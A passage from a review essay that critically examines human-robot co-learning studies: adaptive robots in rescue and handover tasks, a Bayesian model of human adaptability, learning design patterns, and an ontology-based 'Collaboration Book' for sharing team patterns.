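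So far, the evidence supports only the claim that people working with these robots often switched abruptly between recognisable strategies. Slower learning could still underlie these switches. The six people who gradually learned to follow the robot on the leash may have done so through many small, sudden decisions to let go.

### Adapting with and without a model of the partner

Van Zoelen proposes that a machine needs no formal model of its partner. The rescue data do little to support this, because they left it uncertain whether the robot adapted to individual people. The handover study, which she also cites, is better evidence. In pair A, the robot and the person settled on the robot simply letting go of the object, which did not work for pairs B and D. The robot detected its partner's hand and any pull on the object, but had no representation of what the person wanted or was likely to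 do next.

Someone with a goal of their own could even train the robot. When participant D failed an attempt on purpose, the robot could not distinguish this from an accident, but the penalty discouraged its behaviour in either case.

Four years earlier, however, van Zoelen and colleagues, including Neerincx, had called for such models in the rescue paper. Their robot learned only from task rewards, and they thought it made sense for a robot to consider the person's behaviour and preferences as well. Existing user models often overlooked that people keep learning, so the researchers wanted models of the person and the team that allowed for this. They expected a team model to help partners sustain adaptations they had already made.

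Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, had already built a robot with a model of how people adapt. In their example, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor points forwards, but the person does not know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way. The robot may lose the person's trust if it always insists on facing the door, but always giving in leaves the team stuck with the worse method.

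Their robot therefore estimates the person's adaptability, $\alpha$, defined as the probability that the person switches to the robot's way of doing the task after a disagreement. It considers five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the person sticks to their own way, the robot updates its belief $b$ in each value roughly as follows:

$$b'(\alpha) \propto (1-\alpha)\, b(\alpha)$$

Say the robot starts by giving each value a probability of 20%. After one refusal, the probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the expected adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. After a second refusal, the probability that the person will never adapt is 53%. The full model also looks back over the last three steps and allows for random behaviour. The robot uses these probabilities and the rewards for the two ways of carrying the table to choose what to do. It starts by insisting on the better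 way, and switches to the person's way once it is confident that the person won't change.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people, who chose which way to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The study included only people who initially preferred the worse method. One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with a robot that always insisted, and a third with a robot that learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them, a method called cross-training.

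With the adaptive robot, 57% of people switched to the better method, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, and no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one.

In a follow-up with 58 people, those who had not adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they met the robot in a hallway. This suggests that adaptability is partly a lasting trait, which makes it worth modelling. Another follow-up, with 43 people, did not support the idea that stubborn people would trust the robot more over repeated trials and then start to adapt.

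A poor model of the person can also do harm. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that people remember only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the robot and the person kept switching back and forth, like pedestrians trying to get past each other. The robot thought people were adapting to it when they were returning to their own preference.

The comparison with cross-training comes closest to directly testing van Zoelen's proposition, because the cross-trained robot had no model of how people adapt. It doesn't refute her, since the model increased the number of people who adapted to the robot, whereas her claim is about the robot adapting to people. A robot can do that by learning what people prefer or what gets rewarded. Nikolaidis and colleagues also told their robot in advance which method was better, while van Zoelen chose tasks with no clear best solution, where a robot has less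 reason to keep to one method.

Much therefore depends on what adapting "properly" means. If it includes knowing when not to give in, the handover robot is weak evidence, because it could not judge whether a person who resisted it might still change. Van Zoelen has in mind cases where the machine is better at some hard-to-identify part of the job. In those cases, a robot would sometimes need to persist, and an estimate of its partner's willingness to change would be most useful.

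## Tests of tools for sharing what a team has learned

Neither the pairs in the handover study nor the teams in the rescue game had a way to discuss what they had learned. Neerincx and his colleagues have tried two kinds of tool that would let them do so. The first is a scripted exchange in which one partner explains or teaches something to the other. The second is a shared record of collaboration patterns that the robot can carry out.

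### Teaching a robot a rule

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues call the scripted exchanges learning design patterns. They tested two of them in 2022. (Schoonderwoerd and van Zoelen ran the study, and Neerincx, the fourth author, helped with validation and editing.)

In the simulated task, a person and a robot searched buildings after an earthquake and took the victims to a command post. Only the robot could tell whether a building had collapsed and clear its entrance, and only the person could treat the wounded. Halfway through, a second earthquake struck. Participants knew from their instructions that nearby buildings then needed checking again, but the robot did not know this and carried on as before, which surprised them. A hidden operator controlled the robot, following a protocol based on a formal model of its knowledge and goals.

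The two patterns deal with this kind of surprise:

- In the situation report, the person asks the robot to account for a puzzling action. The robot shows the goal behind the action and the beliefs that led to it, so the person can discover that it still thinks it knows the state of the damaged buildings.
- In the knowledge rule, the person teaches the robot an if-then rule. The first half ("if an earthquake hits") is already there, and the person completes the second half with concepts from the robot's own vocabulary, for example that the status of nearby buildings becomes unknown. The robot then shows step by step how the rule will change what it does.

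The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 31. Everyone did the task twice. Between the two runs, 16 people went through both patterns, while the 15 in the control group went straight to the second run. The researchers asked participants to explain the robot's behaviour and rate how fluent the collaboration was, and they recorded how the team performed.

| | Control group, run 1 → run 2 | Learning group, run 1 → run 2 |
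|---|---|---|
| Duration (simulation steps) | 4,014 → 3,068 | 3,236 → 2,731 |
| Score for victims saved and their health | 6.70 → 8.05 | 7.27 → 7.95 |
| Commands sent to the robot | 9.80 → 7.20 | 7.81 → 6.94 |
| Collaboration fluency (1 to 5) | 3.70 → 3.88 | 3.79 → 3.95 |

The learning group understood the robot better. After the second run, all 16 could explain what it had done after the earthquake, compared with 6 of the 15 in the control group. But the learning group had just spent time studying exactly this question, while the control group had done nothing between the runs. A paragraph explaining the robot's mistake might have worked just as well.

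The patterns did not improve the team's performance or its fluency. The control group gained more on the victim score (p = 0.013), but it had started lower, which the researchers attributed to chance. They suggest that the lesson about earthquakes affected too little of the task to make much difference. They also think participants may have ended up supervising the robot because it performed well without them. Many regarded it as a tool rather than a partner.

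The performance test had a more basic problem. The researchers could not put a participant's rule into the robot's model, so they had the operator make the robot respond correctly to the earthquake in everyone's second run. The control teams, who had taught the robot nothing, therefore also got the improved robot, as did the three participants who had written an incorrect rule. Any advantage for the learning group could come only from the participants' better understanding, so the experiment could not show whether teaching the robot improves performance.

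The robot improved equally in both groups, but nine people in the learning group and only two in the control group remarked on this. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues think the exercises made people pay more attention to the robot.

### A second attempt, with lessons in both directions

In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (2025), a follow-up without Neerincx, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues tried to make the robot more of a partner. A program now controlled it, and the robot and its human teammate each started with two pieces of knowledge that the other lacked.

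| Situation | What the team needs to do | Who knows this at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mud on a path | Go around it, because it slows them down | Person |
| Severely wounded victim | Carry the victim together | Person |
| New earthquake | Shelter in a doorway to avoid being slowed down | Robot |
| Jammed door | Remove it together | Robot |

In one condition, the partners could learn these things only from each other's behaviour. The robot would move back and forth in front of a jammed door, for example, or the person would stand next to a severely wounded victim until the robot came to help.

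The other condition added three learning design patterns: explaining, assigning and reflecting. If the person did not react when the robot took shelter, the robot first explained why it was doing so and then asked the person to shelter too. If that failed, the mission's headquarters sent a message asking the person why the robot might be standing in a doorway. The person could also send the robot explanations and assignments from a menu. The researchers had programmed the robot's learning in advance. Once it had helped carry one severely wounded victim, it offered help unprompted from then on.

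Van den Bosch and colleagues report that the added patterns improved people's knowledge and their understanding of the robot, but the teams did not perform better. The outcome was much the same in 2022.

It is harder this time to argue that the lessons were too minor, since all four affected how quickly the team could work. One possible reason is that the comparison group could learn the same things from the robot's behaviour. The robot's messages came only after a person had missed the first hint, so they could help only the people who had missed it. Reading messages also takes time, and here the exchanges interrupted the rescue, whereas in 2022 they took place between runs. Comparing two conditions can't separate these explanations.

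Van den Bosch and colleagues also found that people appreciated the robot more, interacted with it more and showed more commitment than in the previous study. However, the task, the robot and the means of communication had all changed, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

### A vocabulary for collaboration patterns

Researchers can script a lesson about earthquakes because they created the gap in the robot's knowledge. Nobody plans collaboration patterns in advance, so researchers cannot script lessons about them, and the partners need a language to describe them.

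Van Zoelen, van den Bosch, Neerincx and colleagues developed an ontology for this purpose in *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns* (2023). An ontology is a fixed vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. This one covers actors, tasks, objects, locations, the order of the tasks, and the conditions under which a pattern applies. The general concepts stay the same, so both partners can rely on them, but the team can add and revise particular patterns.

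A person writes a pattern by dragging coloured blocks into two areas on the screen, one for the situation and one for what the team does. The paper's main example comes from the 2021 rescue game:

- Situation: there is a pile with both small and large rocks.
- What we do: the person clears away small rocks, then waits while the robot clears away large rocks.

The robot can compare the first part with what is in front of it and carry out its share of the second part. Van Zoelen and colleagues chose blocks over ordinary language so that people could write only what the ontology can represent.

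The researchers tested the vocabulary with ten students finishing master's degrees related to AI. After practising the rescue task, each student watched 14 short clips of earlier teams and described the patterns they saw. The researchers had already found a pattern in every clip and compared the students' descriptions with their own. They report that the students' descriptions made sense and at least partly matched theirs, but do not say how many were correct.

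The students consistently left out the person's waiting, although they often included the robot's. Without it, the example above becomes two separate jobs, with the person clearing small rocks and the robot clearing large ones. A robot that reads this version can't tell that the person is waiting for it. The omission is serious because waiting for the robot and then responding was one of the main ways people adapted in the 2021 game.

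Students also had trouble describing clips in which a person steered the robot. Some wrote that the person stood still or moved back and forth, and others wrote that the robot moved to the person. Many wanted to express that one action caused another, which the blocks did not allow. Some wrote separate patterns for the two partners instead of describing their interaction. Van Zoelen and colleagues conclude that the ontology needs to represent simultaneous actions, and conditions that must hold before an action or result from it.

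Noticing a pattern is also easier while watching a clip than while taking part in the task. The students knew that they were looking for patterns and did not have to move rocks at the same time.

### The Collaboration Book

In the final experiment of her thesis, van Zoelen gave the ontology and its interface, together called the Collaboration Book, to people working with an adaptive machine. When they noticed a pattern worth keeping, they could write it down, and the machine would then carry it out whenever the situation matched. Other teams did the task without the Book. The experiment was the group's first to combine both stages of co-learning.

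According to the thesis summary, teams with the Book improved more over time than teams without it, but they lost this advantage in more complex situations. People rated the quality of the collaboration much higher when they had the Book. People in this experiment also used their tool to direct the machine, and van Zoelen thinks this broke the mutual adaptation that the other teams kept.

The 2022 and 2025 experiments had found no such improvement. In both, the researchers decided what the team should learn and programmed or scripted how the robot would respond. With the Book, people could change the machine's behaviour in whatever way they thought would help. However, the result does not show that mutual adaptation made the teams better, because it had broken down in the teams that improved more.

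The higher ratings are also ambiguous, because they could mean that the partners worked together more smoothly or that people enjoy a collaboration more when their partner does what they want.

### Passing a pattern on to a new partner

Patterns stored in a fixed form should also be useful to other teams. Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026) tested this in *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* by giving the robot a pattern before it met its new partner.

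They started with 209 patterns that participants had written in earlier studies with the rescue task, which give a good impression of what people use such an interface for. By the paper's counts, the patterns contain 406 steps for the robot and 140 for the person, and at least 91 of the patterns contain no step for the person. This imbalance fits van Zoelen's finding and the students' habit of leaving out the person's waiting. It doesn't prove that people were giving orders, since the robot can do more in this task and people hardly need written instructions for themselves.

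To choose a pattern, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to represent each one as a list of numbers, so that similar patterns had similar numbers. They then sorted the patterns into five clusters. They picked a cluster of simple patterns whose users had rescued the victim in 42% of cases, compared with about 27% across all patterns. From that cluster, they took the pattern closest to the centre. In this pattern, if there is a large rock on top of the pile, the robot should pick it up and drop it on the right side of the field.

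Twenty students then played eight rounds with a robot that had this pattern from the start. Kim and colleagues compared them with participants in an earlier study, whose robot started with no patterns.

| | No stored pattern | Stored pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Victim rescued, all rounds | 25.7% | 41.3% |
| Victim rescued, round 1 | 0% | 55% |
| Victim rescued, round 4 | 47.6% | 75% |
| Victim rescued, round 7 | 23.8% | 5% |
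| Victim rescued, round 8 | 25% | 10% |
| Average harm to the victim, all rounds | 422 | 513 |
| Average harm to the victim, round 8 | 535 | 1,190 |

The stored pattern helped most in round 1, before the partners had much chance to adapt to each other. In the last two rounds, it seems to have done harm. By then the task included the brown rock, but the pattern's condition mentions only a large rock on top of the pile, so the robot would have kept removing large rocks even where this had become riskier. Kim and colleagues consider such a mismatch a likely explanation, and say the greater harm came from rocks falling when the robot removed large ones.

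Something similar may explain why the Collaboration Book's advantage disappeared in complex situations. A pattern that works in an easy level can be too crude for a harder one, and the machine will still carry it out. People with the Book could revise their patterns, but they first had to work out which one was causing the problem.

Kim and colleagues did not assign participants to the two groups at random, and each participant's eight rounds are not independent of one another. They also did not test a pattern chosen at random or by an expert, so their selection method may have contributed nothing. Any sensible rule about large rocks might have helped in the early rounds.

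It is also debatable whether this was a collaboration pattern. The earlier participant passed on a rule for operating the robot, with no step for the person, who, unlike the robot, can foresee which rocks will fall.

### Why did people take control?

Van Zoelen interprets the Collaboration Book experiment and the 2025 follow-up as evidence that people like to control machines as tools. Her interpretation also fits the fact that many participants in 2022 saw the robot as a tool.

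*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) offers some outside support. A human expert controlled the supposed AI in that study, yet teams with this "AI" performed worse than all-human teams, and the gap grew as the task became harder. A competent partner may therefore not be enough if people think it is a machine. However, this finding is about team performance and doesn't show whether anyone tried to take charge.

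The other possible explanation is the interface. Only the person could write in the Collaboration Book, and the machine's role was to carry out what the person wrote, so almost anything written for the machine would work as an instruction. The ontology paper describes a more balanced process, in which either partner can recognise a pattern and the two then refine it until they agree. The Book supported only the person's part in this process, and van Zoelen lists pattern recognition by the machine as future work.

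Two findings support this second reading. Members of the teams without the Book did adapt to each other, which would be odd if people refused to treat a machine as a partner. The ten students who watched the clips also left out the person's waiting, though they had no robot to control. People may not think of waiting as an action worth recording, in which case their patterns will look like orders whatever their attitude to the machine.

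Neither finding rules out a preference for control. People without the Book may have adapted only because they had no way to give orders. The most plausible account is both that many people would rather direct a machine than negotiate with it and that the Book made this easy.

Only the person can write in the book, so a machine that has found a useful way of working cannot propose it there. In the rescue task, the person's foresight often makes it sensible for them to direct the robot anyway. The loss is greater when the machine is better at some part of the job and the person has not noticed.

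An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by letting both partners propose patterns and reject each other's, and by telling half of the participants that their partner is human. If the participants who were told this still mostly wrote orders, their attitude to machines could not be the main reason for the orders.
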